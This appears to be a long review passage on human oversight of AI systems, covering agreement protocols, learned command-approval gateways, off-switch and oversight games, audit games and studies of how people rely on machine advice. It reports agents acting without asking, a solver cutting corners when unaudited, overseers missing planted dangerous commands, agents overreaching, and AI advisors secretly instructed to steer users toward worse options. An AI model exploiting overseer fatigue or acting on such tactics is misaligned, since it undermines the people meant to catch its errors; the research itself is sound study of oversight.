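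Noorani and colleagues tested the lists on 50 people, who briefly saw a cluttered image and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. With one version of the algorithm, people abandoned a right answer 35.3% of the time when the AI's list left it out and 5.1% of the time when the list included it. With another, people who had missed the right answer found it only 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. Harder images could explain part of these gaps, but people randomly assigned to an AI with a stricter limit on removals also abandoned fewer right answers.

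The experiment adjusted the thresholds in one sequence across all participants. The error rate therefore met the target for the group as a whole, but any one participant's rate could have been far higher.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. Scott Aaronson later showed that such reasoners get close to agreement after a limited number of messages, however complicated their evidence is.

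*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces ideal reasoning with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. A doctor and a model take turns estimating the chance of an outcome and stop when their estimates are close. The condition requires each party's estimates to be calibrated for every value of the other's previous estimate. For example, the outcome must occur in 80% of the cases where the model estimates 60% and the doctor replies with 80%.

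In these cases, the doctor's reply lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. The reduction is the square of the gap between the two estimates, so every substantial disagreement leads to a substantial improvement. Squared error can't fall below zero, which limits how many of these disagreements there can be. Collina and colleagues prove that after at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the two estimates are within ε of each other in all but a share δ of cases. The final estimates have a lower average squared error than either party's first estimate.

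To agree within 0.1 in 90% of cases, the parties may need up to about 1,000 rounds per case, which no doctor would tolerate. The number of cases needed before the guarantee takes effect grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion in this example before constant factors. These are worst-case figures, and real conversations might be much shorter. If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the bound on rounds falls to 1/(εδ), or about 100.

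Two parties can also agree without using everything they know. A doctor who repeats a calibrated model's estimate satisfies conversation calibration, and the two agree at once, but her own knowledge contributes nothing. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even ideal reasoners fail to combine what they know. Alice and Bob each see one random bit, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, so both give a probability of 50% and agree immediately, although they would have known the answer if they had shared their bits.

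The 2025 paper adds two conditions that rule out these failures. First, each party must use their own information well, meaning that among all cases with the same pair of successive estimates, no allowed formula based on that party's information would have done better. This excludes the doctor who repeats the model's estimate when she could improve on it. Second, whenever some formula using both parties' information beats a constant guess, a formula using only one party's information must also beat it. This condition, called weak learning, excludes the two-bit example. Together, the conditions guarantee that the final estimates are at least as accurate as those of the best formula using both parties' information within a chosen class, such as linear formulas.

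An algorithm can make the model satisfy conversation calibration whatever the person does, but nothing can force the person to satisfy it. Her estimates have to stay well calibrated and take the model's estimates into account, and she has to find out the outcome of each case. The guarantee holds however the cases change, but it no longer applies if she gets tired and the outcomes she puts at 80% start happening only 65% of the time.

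Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested the idea on AI agents with different views of a maze. They also analyzed a simpler task that shows what agents lose by exchanging only actions. Suppose Alice's first clue makes an option 70% likely to be right, and Bob's clue lowers this to 55%. If he reports 55%, Alice can use another clue to lower it to 45% and reject the option. If he reports only "accept", she can't tell that his clue counted against the option, so she sticks with her first answer. In one version of the task, this leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

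In the maze, language models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that stated only actions, because the probabilities were biased. Correcting the probabilities with a program trained on past conversations consistently helped. Shi and colleagues show why this can work even if an agent is overconfident or leans toward the previous speaker's estimate. Suppose an agent's evidence supports 40%, but it adds half the difference between the previous estimate and 50%. If the previous estimate was 80%, the agent adds 15 points and reports 55%. A program that has learned this habit can subtract the 15 points to recover the 40%. The same correction might work for a person, as long as the habit stays the same.

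### Learning which commands to allow

A router that sends a programmer every doubtful command from her coding agent would bring back approval fatigue. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) describes a gateway that learns from her past approvals and refusals which commands to allow, block or ask her about.

For each command, the gateway uses a Gaussian process to estimate the probability that she would approve it. In this statistical model, evidence about one command also counts, to a lesser degree, toward similar ones. If she refuses to let the agent delete a database table, for example, the gateway also lowers its estimate that she would approve emptying one. It allows a command if the probability is above a high threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a low one, and otherwise prompts her to decide.

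Uncertainty moves the estimate toward 50%, so the gateway tends to ask about unfamiliar commands. The estimate is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the command's estimated acceptability, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If μ is 2 and σ is 0, the probability is 98%. If σ rises to 2, the probability falls to 81%, so a gateway that requires 90% would ask.

Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor who made 1,500 decisions in each of six runs. In the validation phase, the gateway decided 68% of commands without asking the supervisor and was right 97.3% of the time. A version that learned about each tool separately was right 69% of the time. Over the phases included in the count, the gateway asked roughly 508 times, compared with 940 if it had asked about every command. These are simulation results, and Ou doesn't prove any theorem about accuracy or safety.

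The gateway gives a supervisor's recent decisions more weight because her tolerance for risk may change. In the simulation, that tolerance changed abruptly halfway through, and the gateway adapted. But Ou also found that asking only about uncertain commands taught the gateway no more than asking about random ones, with accuracies of 76.5% and 78.4% respectively. Once the gateway is confident about a kind of command, it stops asking and won't detect when the supervisor changes her mind. The router that stops deferring to a tired radiologist has the same problem. Occasional questions about commands the gateway is already confident about would help, but they would interrupt the supervisor more often.

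More seriously, "right" here means matching the supervisor's tolerance for risk, not avoiding harm. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. A gateway that learned this rate perfectly and allowed any command with a predicted approval rate above 85% would run such commands without requesting approval.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared action-by-action approval, automated review, and rules that users wrote in advance. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that a human explicitly approved most of these overreaching actions. Approvals like these would be poor training data.

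Giving recent decisions more weight could make this worse. If a supervisor approves more commands because she has stopped reading them, the gateway sends her fewer for approval, just as it would if the agent had earned her trust. Planted commands like Anthropic's could show whether she is still reading.

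## Games in which the machine asks and the person oversees

Ou's gateway decides when to ask the supervisor by predicting what she would approve. It treats her as a source of data, but she can also respond to the machine. The value of a question depends on how well she will answer it, and how closely she should look depends on what she learns from the question. Game-theoretic models represent both choices. In the steering games described earlier, the driver and the machine had different targets. Most models of asking and overseeing give the person and the machine the same payoff, so bad outcomes come mainly from one side lacking information or from the effort needed to get it.

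### Deferring to someone who knows what she wants

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game and reduces the search for the best pair of strategies to a POMDP. In a small example, Javdani and colleagues programmed a robot arm to infer which object a user wanted. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to a Minecraft environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

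The person's role in this theory is demanding. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), at the optimum she chooses her actions partly to teach the machine what she wants, and the machine interprets them that way. Someone who does the task without trying to teach the machine could therefore mislead it.

Learning good strategies is also hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents algorithms for repeated games. With them, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

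*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-step version to study whether a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +10 to the person overseeing it with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot can't tell which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, because every mistake loses 10 points, whether she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting therefore beats acting at once only if ε is below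 0.4.

That threshold is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a flawless person is never worse than acting, and is better if the action might be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that the robot defers to an imperfect person only if it is uncertain. Sometimes it shouldn't defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach the off switch.

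People probably make more mistakes when little is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth −1 about 45% of the time. Her overall error rate would then understate how well she supervises, because it counts minor mistakes the same as serious ones.

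In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what its evidence supported. Making a robot very unsure of itself, in the hope of making it safer, can therefore lower the payoff. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a blocked one 0, and the person errs 10% of the time. If the robot is right 95% of the time, acting is worth 9 on average and waiting for the person's decision is worth 8.5, so a robot that underestimates itself and always waits loses an average of half a point each time. Overconfidence loses more in this example. A robot that is right 60% of the time but estimates 95% will act and average 2, when waiting would average 5.

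Calibrated confidence therefore helps the machine rely on the person appropriately. The game doesn't cover the person's reliance on the machine, because she already knows whether the action is good, so she learns nothing from the machine's proposal.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a user's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

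| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The best strategy is for the assistant to run version 1.0 code without asking and ask only about version 2.0 code. The average then rises to 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs version 1.0 code on a version 2.0 system, which loses a point.

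Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, sharing more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, telling the user her exact version raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks less often. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can change the best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. How often a machine defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it shares decisions with a person.

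These results assume that the user understands what a question implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) calculates what happens when she doesn't. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The shelf is sound with probability 0.7, in which case the retrieval is worth 430 points. A bracket is failing with probability 0.3, in which case the retrieval is worth −840. Only the robot's sensors can detect the difference.

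The operator knows only the averages, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49 points, and lets it go ahead. If she would do the same when asked, asking would lose 100 points without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even when it has detected a failing bracket.

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when a bracket is failing. The operator stops the retrieval as soon as the robot asks. The robot puts the chance that it is working for an operator who would want to stop at 50%. Even so, asking raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96 points per proposal.

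The operator who ignores the question already has calibrated trust, but she lacks the information about the particular case that a question can give her.

A question can be informative even if the robot sometimes asks about sound shelves. With Tong's numbers, the operator should respond to a question by stopping the retrieval as long as the robot asks about fewer than 84% of sound shelves. If only 3% of brackets were failing, that limit would drop to about 6%. Unnecessary questions are therefore most damaging when hazards are rare, for the same reason that false alarms are.

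Tong also considers repeated proposals where the hazard persists. The operator can learn from accidents, because the robot drops or topples something in 90% of hazardous retrievals and never in safe ones. The robot can instead ask from the start, so that she knows to intervene from the second proposal onward, even though she ignores the first question. This avoids further accidents, but she must know that the robot asks only about hazards.

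### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of shared decisions. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
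| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep, replace or stop it |

The person cannot override the AI when it plays, so the safety of the game depends on the AI choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible or too costly. Claude Code users, by contrast, once had a veto by default.

Their main result assumes that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single function, Φ, of both strategies, and whenever one player changes strategy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's expected reward, V, then has two parts:

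V_AI = Φ + U_AI

V_person = Φ + U_person

U_AI depends only on the person's strategy, and U_person depends only on the AI's. Overman and Bayati add the "ask-burden" assumption that U_person doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing.

To prove this, suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation and gains 3 points, while the person's strategy stays the same. U_AI depends only on the person's strategy, so it doesn't change, and Φ must have risen by 3. The person's reward changes by those 3 points plus the change in U_person, which isn't negative under the ask-burden assumption, so she gains at least 3 points. The same argument works for a gain of any size, so the person can't lose when the AI gains by acting alone.

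The premises already assume most of what the result concludes. Overman and Bayati satisfy them mainly by giving both players identical rewards. The result then follows immediately, because anything that benefits the AI benefits the person by the same amount.

Another version of the game has different rewards, and the person's only choices are to allow an action or shut the system down. It assumes that the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the AI. This assumption rules out the most worrying case, where the AI benefits from an action that harms her.

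The ask-burden assumption can also fail, because being asked may help the person keep track of what the AI is doing. If the AI gains 3 points by acting alone, and the lost benefit was worth 5 points to her, she ends up 2 points worse off.

Overman and Bayati show how the guarantee weakens when the players' rewards are only approximately the same. Suppose each player's reward at each step is a shared amount plus a private amount no larger than κ. If the AI gains by acting alone, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the person could lose up to 4 points, or 400 times κ, because small differences can accumulate over a long task.

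### A safe equilibrium and an unsafe one

The guarantee also takes the person's strategy as given. One of Overman and Bayati's scenarios shows why this matters. A user asks an AI to let her party guests in through a smart lock, and it has to work out whom she invited. If it acts alone, there is an 80% chance of a violation that costs 40 points, so the expected loss is 32. Asking costs 3 points, and so does overseeing. If oversight always prevents the violation, and later steps are left aside, both players receive the following payoffs:

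| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the person to oversee, but it is also a Nash equilibrium for the AI to play (act without asking) and the person to trust. If the person always trusts, asking lowers both scores by 3 points and prevents nothing. If the AI never asks, overseeing is equally useless. The main result still holds, because when the AI stops asking a person who always trusts, both gain 3 points, although both still lose 32.

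Overman and Bayati's second result assumes that at least one joint strategy never leads to an unsafe action. Among such strategies, one has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. It is an equilibrium within the safe set because neither player can reduce that cost alone without making the joint strategy unsafe. In the smart-lock example, the only safe choice is to ask and oversee.

This shows that a safe equilibrium with minimal oversight exists, but not that the players will reach it. Overman and Bayati also cite a proof that players who learn independently in a potential game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which could be the unsafe one. At these payoffs, the AI does better by asking if the person oversees more than about 9% of the time, and the person does better by overseeing if the AI asks more than about 9% of the time. Two players who start out cautious should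 therefore end up in the safe equilibrium.

A designer could instead make the penalty for a violation so large that unsafe strategies are never worthwhile. Overman and Bayati derive how large it must be by assuming that every unsafe strategy has at least a fixed probability of a violation. That assumption fails if strategies can be random, since a person might neglect to oversee only once in a million steps. Their formula also applies the full penalty to late violations, although a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces the penalty at step 200 to 13% of its full value.

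A third result limits how much oversight can harm the original task. If each correction loses at most ε in expected task reward, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10 points, which equals the reward for reaching the goal in the first experiment. The limit allows for a correction at every step, so the actual loss should be smaller if corrections are rare. If the only correction is a shutdown, the limit applies only where shutting down loses almost no task reward.

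### Experiments without people

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to find an efficient route to a goal, then put lava in three places along its path. When the agent asked and the person oversaw, the program replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. The random choice represents a supervisor who can recognize danger but doesn't know the best route.

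Both players were simple programs that learned by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28.2%, and the agent still reached the goal. The final strategy was safe, but the players learned it by entering the lava, which would be unacceptable outside a simulation. A real supervisor would also have to intervene in more than a quarter of the steps.

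In another version, asking reduced the AI's reward by 0.05 points and overseeing reduced the person's by 0.5. Violations again fell to zero, with the AI asking in about 40% of steps and the person overseeing in about 32%. The guarantee for approximately equal rewards doesn't explain this good result, because with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it allows the person to lose up to 200 points, equal to the penalty for four violations.

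The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a series of steps and set the probability of harm at the risky ones. Overman and Bayati then trained two versions of another language model, one to play the AI and one to play the person. Both began by intervening in about 85% of risky steps, well within the range that should lead to the safe equilibrium. Over ten training runs, the AI asked and the "person" oversaw more than 99% of the time at risky steps. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9% of the time and the "person" oversaw 2.7%.

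The results show that two language models can learn to coordinate when they see the same description of each step and receive the same reward. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. In their scenarios, they also assume that a step is always safe if the AI asks and the person oversees, which makes the person as flawless as the ideal person in the off-switch game.

In the smart-lock example, if the overseer misses the problem with probability m, asking and overseeing is worth −6 − 32m. This is better than letting the AI act alone only if m is below 81%. Anthropic's testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands planted among routine ones. If the overseer missed the problem that often here, asking would be wasted effort, and the best joint strategy would be the one with the violations. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but the benefit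 of asking clearly depends on how well the overseer reviews.

### When checking is worth its cost

In the games above, the hazards stay the same however closely the person checks. But if the machine or its maker responds to being checked, the machine's reliability depends on the person's behavior.

The simplest model of this is an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI that solves tasks and an auditor that may check its answers. Training rewards the solver for persuasive answers, so it gains from cutting corners unless the auditor catches it. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and earns 10 for catching a bad answer. Auditing would be a waste if the solver always did good work, but the solver would cut corners if nobody audited, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomize.

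The auditor breaks even when 10% of answers are bad, so the solver does good work 90% of the time. If the solver gains 2 points by cutting corners and loses 10 if caught, the solver breaks even when the auditor checks 20% of its answers. Doubling the penalty to 20 points halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good work at 90%. Halving the points the auditor loses per audit raises that share to 95%.

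The auditor here is another AI model, but a person who spends time on each check has similar incentives. Reliability in this game depends on the cost of checking, so there is no fixed level for trust to match. At equilibrium, the auditor gets the same payoff whether it checks everything or nothing, so no particular level of reliance is the right one. Agarwal and colleagues add that the equilibrium generally isn't stable, so players who adjust gradually may never settle there.

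Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study repeated dealings between users and AI developers. They define trust as checking less often, which is really a form of reliance. One of their strategies is to check every time until the developer has behaved safely for a set number of rounds, then check only occasionally. Suppose a safe system is worth 1 point per round, an unsafe one is worth −1, and each check costs 0.2. Over 100 rounds, the average payoffs per round are:

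| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system and never check | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Check every round | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| After ten safe rounds, check 10% of the time | 0.96 | −0.21 |

A user who checks occasionally gets nearly all the benefit of a safe system and avoids most of the harm from an unsafe one. But if fewer than about 4.6% of developers are unsafe, a user does slightly better by never checking. As more users stop checking, unsafe development can become profitable again, unless the penalty for it exceeds the money it saves.

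Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The third occurs when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. These results come from mathematical analysis and simulation of a model in which users copy successful strategies or learn from their own payoffs.

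Earlier models also support occasional checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) finds that occasional checking does best when the interaction is moderately important and lasts many rounds. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) finds that such checking promotes cooperation most when the temptation to cheat is large.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating to AI without verification can suit each user but lower the standard of shared knowledge for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, a user could rely on the AI as much as is good for her but more than is good for everyone else. Hila proposes that communities and institutions set norms for verification. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

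Contracts can make checking cheaper. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who can't see whether an AI provider has used a good model or a cheap one. The customer uses the result of a free, quick evaluation to decide whether to pay for a thorough one. This saves money if the quick result is informative. In one of the paper's examples, the quick result reveals nothing, the good model costs the provider 1 point more to run, and its output is worth 2 points to the customer. The customer has to pay 1 point for a thorough evaluation and 1 to the provider, so nothing is left of the 2 points.

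In theory, random checks can solve this. If the customer evaluates 1% of the work and pays 100 points whenever it proves good, the provider still earns 1 point on average, and evaluation costs only 0.01. Checking less often and paying more would always be slightly better, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts unrealistic and restore an equilibrium by limiting the payments or by assuming that the customer can't commit to a rate of checking. Without that commitment, a customer who is confident the provider used the good model would skip the check to save money, and the provider could then use the cheap one without being caught.

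## Whether people weigh machine advice as the models assume

Tong's warehouse operator stops the retrieval because she works out what the robot's question means. Many results about reliance assume that people can draw this kind of conclusion, and only experiments can show how far they do. Four assumptions recur: people give advice the weight it deserves, their stated trust predicts what they do, they can tell good advice from bad, and each case has a right answer that they eventually learn.

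### Giving advice its proper weight

A rational person who knows how good she and the AI each are should do at least as well with the AI as the better of the two does alone. To test whether real pairs do, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs did worse than the better party alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation) of −0.23. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the better party averages 70, the pair averages 67.7.

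AI may still have improved people's performance. A doctor who improves from 70% to 80% with help from an AI that is right 85% of the time counts as a loss here, because the AI alone would have done better. And if an experimenter doesn't tell participants how accurate the AI is, they can't know whose answer to favor, however well they reason. So the average shows that pairs could have done better, but not that people misjudged the evidence they had.

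The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Pairs tended to gain when creating content, according to MIT Sloan's summary, and when people were better at the task than the AI. Perhaps someone who can outperform the AI can also judge its suggestions. If so, better models improve the advice but leave fewer people able to check it. The experiments predate today's models, so −0.23 is a poor estimate for 2026.

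The Max Planck Society's later *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone because the two made different mistakes. But the gain came from pooling separate diagnoses, and no doctor had to decide how much to trust a model's diagnosis.

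Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied that decision by varying whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions didn't on average, even though the AI did better than two-thirds of the radiologists (*A Better Way to Think About AI*, The Atlantic, 2025). The radiologists often overrode even the AI's confident predictions.

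Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew.

Suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia. For one X-ray, the radiologist's own reading gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction alone would give 9 to 1. If the two judgments are independent, the combined odds are 36 to 1, or 97%. But both may be based on the same shadow. If the AI's prediction only triples the odds once her own reading is taken into account, the correct odds are 12 to 1, or 92%, and assuming independence makes her too confident. If she assumes independence but also underweights the AI's prediction, treating its factor of 9 as a factor of 3, the two mistakes cancel and she arrives at the correct 12 to 1.

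Underweighting the AI's prediction can lead her to keep a diagnosis she should change. Suppose the evidence really is independent this time, and the AI's prediction gives odds of 9 to 1 against pneumonia. The combined odds of pneumonia are 4 to 9, or 31%, so she should change her diagnosis. If she counts the 9 as a 3, she gets 4 to 3, or 57%, and keeps it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AI can correct her only when it disagrees with her, so underweighting is harmful in those cases.

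The premise has some support. In the predictions that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalyzed, people's confidence rose with the AI's, and the largest group in Chung and Yang's threat-detection experiment gave successes and failures similar weight. People generally adjust in the right direction, but the radiologists adjusted by the wrong amount.

Several guarantees also require people to give the advice the right amount of weight. The theorem that access to an AI can't hurt assumes a person who updates correctly. The agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues require each party's estimates to stay calibrated given the other's, and a radiologist who double-counts evidence will break that condition. Multicalibrated confidence figures are especially vulnerable to this error. A safety filter is unaffected because it limits the executed action whatever the person believes.

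### What people say about their trust

Designers who ask people about their trust usually want to predict how they will behave. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared reported trust with behavior in 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one technology company. The task, taken from the company's hiring process for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Each participant worked on it with a coding agent for 30 minutes while thinking aloud.

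Before starting, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who gave higher ratings tended to be more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). Their work was not detectably more complete or more valid. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality of work.

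Participants also rated their own involvement on a five-level scale, from none (leaving everything to the agent) to full. Two researchers then rated each session on the same scale. Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. None of the eight experts matched the researchers' rating, as three overstated their involvement and five understated it. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the experts as calibrated or inclined to underestimate themselves, because their average gap was only −0.12 levels.

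Part of the gap may arise because the self-ratings described people's usual work, while the exercise was short and unfamiliar. One expert said that he normally reads only the agent's summaries but works more manually at first with a new dataset.

Two data scientists in the study had almost the same trust score, close to the group's average. One handed the work to three subagents, read none of their reasoning and ran out of time before he could review the result. The other steered the agent himself and could answer every question about his model afterwards, but completed only an eighth of the required notebook. The participant with the lowest trust score, a designer, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She delegated because she lacked the expertise to do the work herself.

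Observed involvement was much more informative. People who were more involved understood the result better (0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59).

Stated trust matches behavior more closely in narrower settings. In the delivery-robot experiment, people's trust ratings rose with the trust that the model inferred from their choices, and in *Adjust for Trust* people who reported more trust accepted more assistance. Those participants were rating a particular machine after using it repeatedly for one kind of decision. The question of how much a product manager trusts AI with data science is vaguer, so it isn't surprising that her answer predicts her behavior less well.

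When people's trust doesn't guide their actions, a proof that trust settles may be of little use in predicting what they will do. A planner that assumes trust does guide them can also make serious mistakes. Chen and colleagues' unreliable robot reaches for the glass first because a person with low trust will probably stop it. If that person goes along anyway, as the designer did because she saw no alternative, the robot will probably drop the glass. Yu and colleagues' trust targets have a similar weakness, because a driver can report a trust of 6 out of 7 whether or not she is watching the road.

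### Telling good advice from bad

The dataset in the hiring exercise had no record of who had left the company, and participants were told this in the instructions. If a participant only pasted in the instructions, the agent tended to construct a substitute label from some of the variables and then use the same variables to predict it. For example, a program might mark everyone with short hours and few meetings as a leaver, then report that short hours and few meetings predict leaving. This error, which data scientists call label leakage, can produce a reported accuracy above 90% that doesn't measure how well the program predicts who actually leaves.

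Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models contained the leak. None of the 11 people who submitted those models noticed it, including four experts. Only two people in the study, both expert data scientists, recognized the problem or deliberately avoided it. Two designers kept reading through the agent's output, and each scored 38% for validity. Two other participants had the agent review its own work and finished everything the instructions asked for, but missed the leak.

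People also missed errors in a separate exercise without the AI agent. The text of one analysis showed that it wrongly left out everyone who hadn't adopted the software under study, and 70% of participants spotted this flaw. Nobody noticed that another passage explained what a negative correlation would mean, even though the reported correlations were practically zero. Catching that error required checking the text against the numbers, as does catching a polished mistake by an agent.

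Advice can also be deliberately bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI advisor. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Two of the three advisors had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. If one person in five would otherwise have preferred the inferior option, multiplying the odds by five raises that share to more than half.

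In the financial scenarios, between 79% and 87% of participants called the misleading advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, participants rated one misleading advisor almost as helpful as the neutral one (86.5% against 87.2%). So people could tell the advisors apart to some extent, but not nearly well enough to protect themselves.

Expertise helps, though unevenly. In Ma and colleagues' study, experts scored 51% on questions about their own model and novices 22%, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment with 976 managers, in which experienced managers produced better work with AI without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without producing better work. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which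 the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that machine advice can't make the best experts perform worse.

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who discussed questions with a chatbot could often tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Those were multiple-choice questions, and participants could reason through each one. Judging a notebook full of generated code in half an hour is much harder.

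This premise matters most for the guarantee of calibrated reliance, which requires people to pick the right cases. It also matters for any safety argument that relies on a person to decide the hard cases. In the off-switch game, a robot gains by waiting only if the person blocks bad actions. If the 11 participants with leaky models had been the overseers, asking them whether to proceed would have taken time without changing the outcome. The safe equilibrium in Overman and Bayati's game also depends on oversight catching the problem.

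### Judgment calls with no right answer

Leakage is a definite mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that many decisions in expert work instead have more than one defensible answer, and that experts who use an agent usually assume they still make those decisions themselves. The trial it summarizes, reported by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in October 2026.

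Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked with Claude Code to evaluate a farm advisory program for a fictional cooperative. At the end they recommended either extending the program to all farms or discontinuing it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced on the way:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
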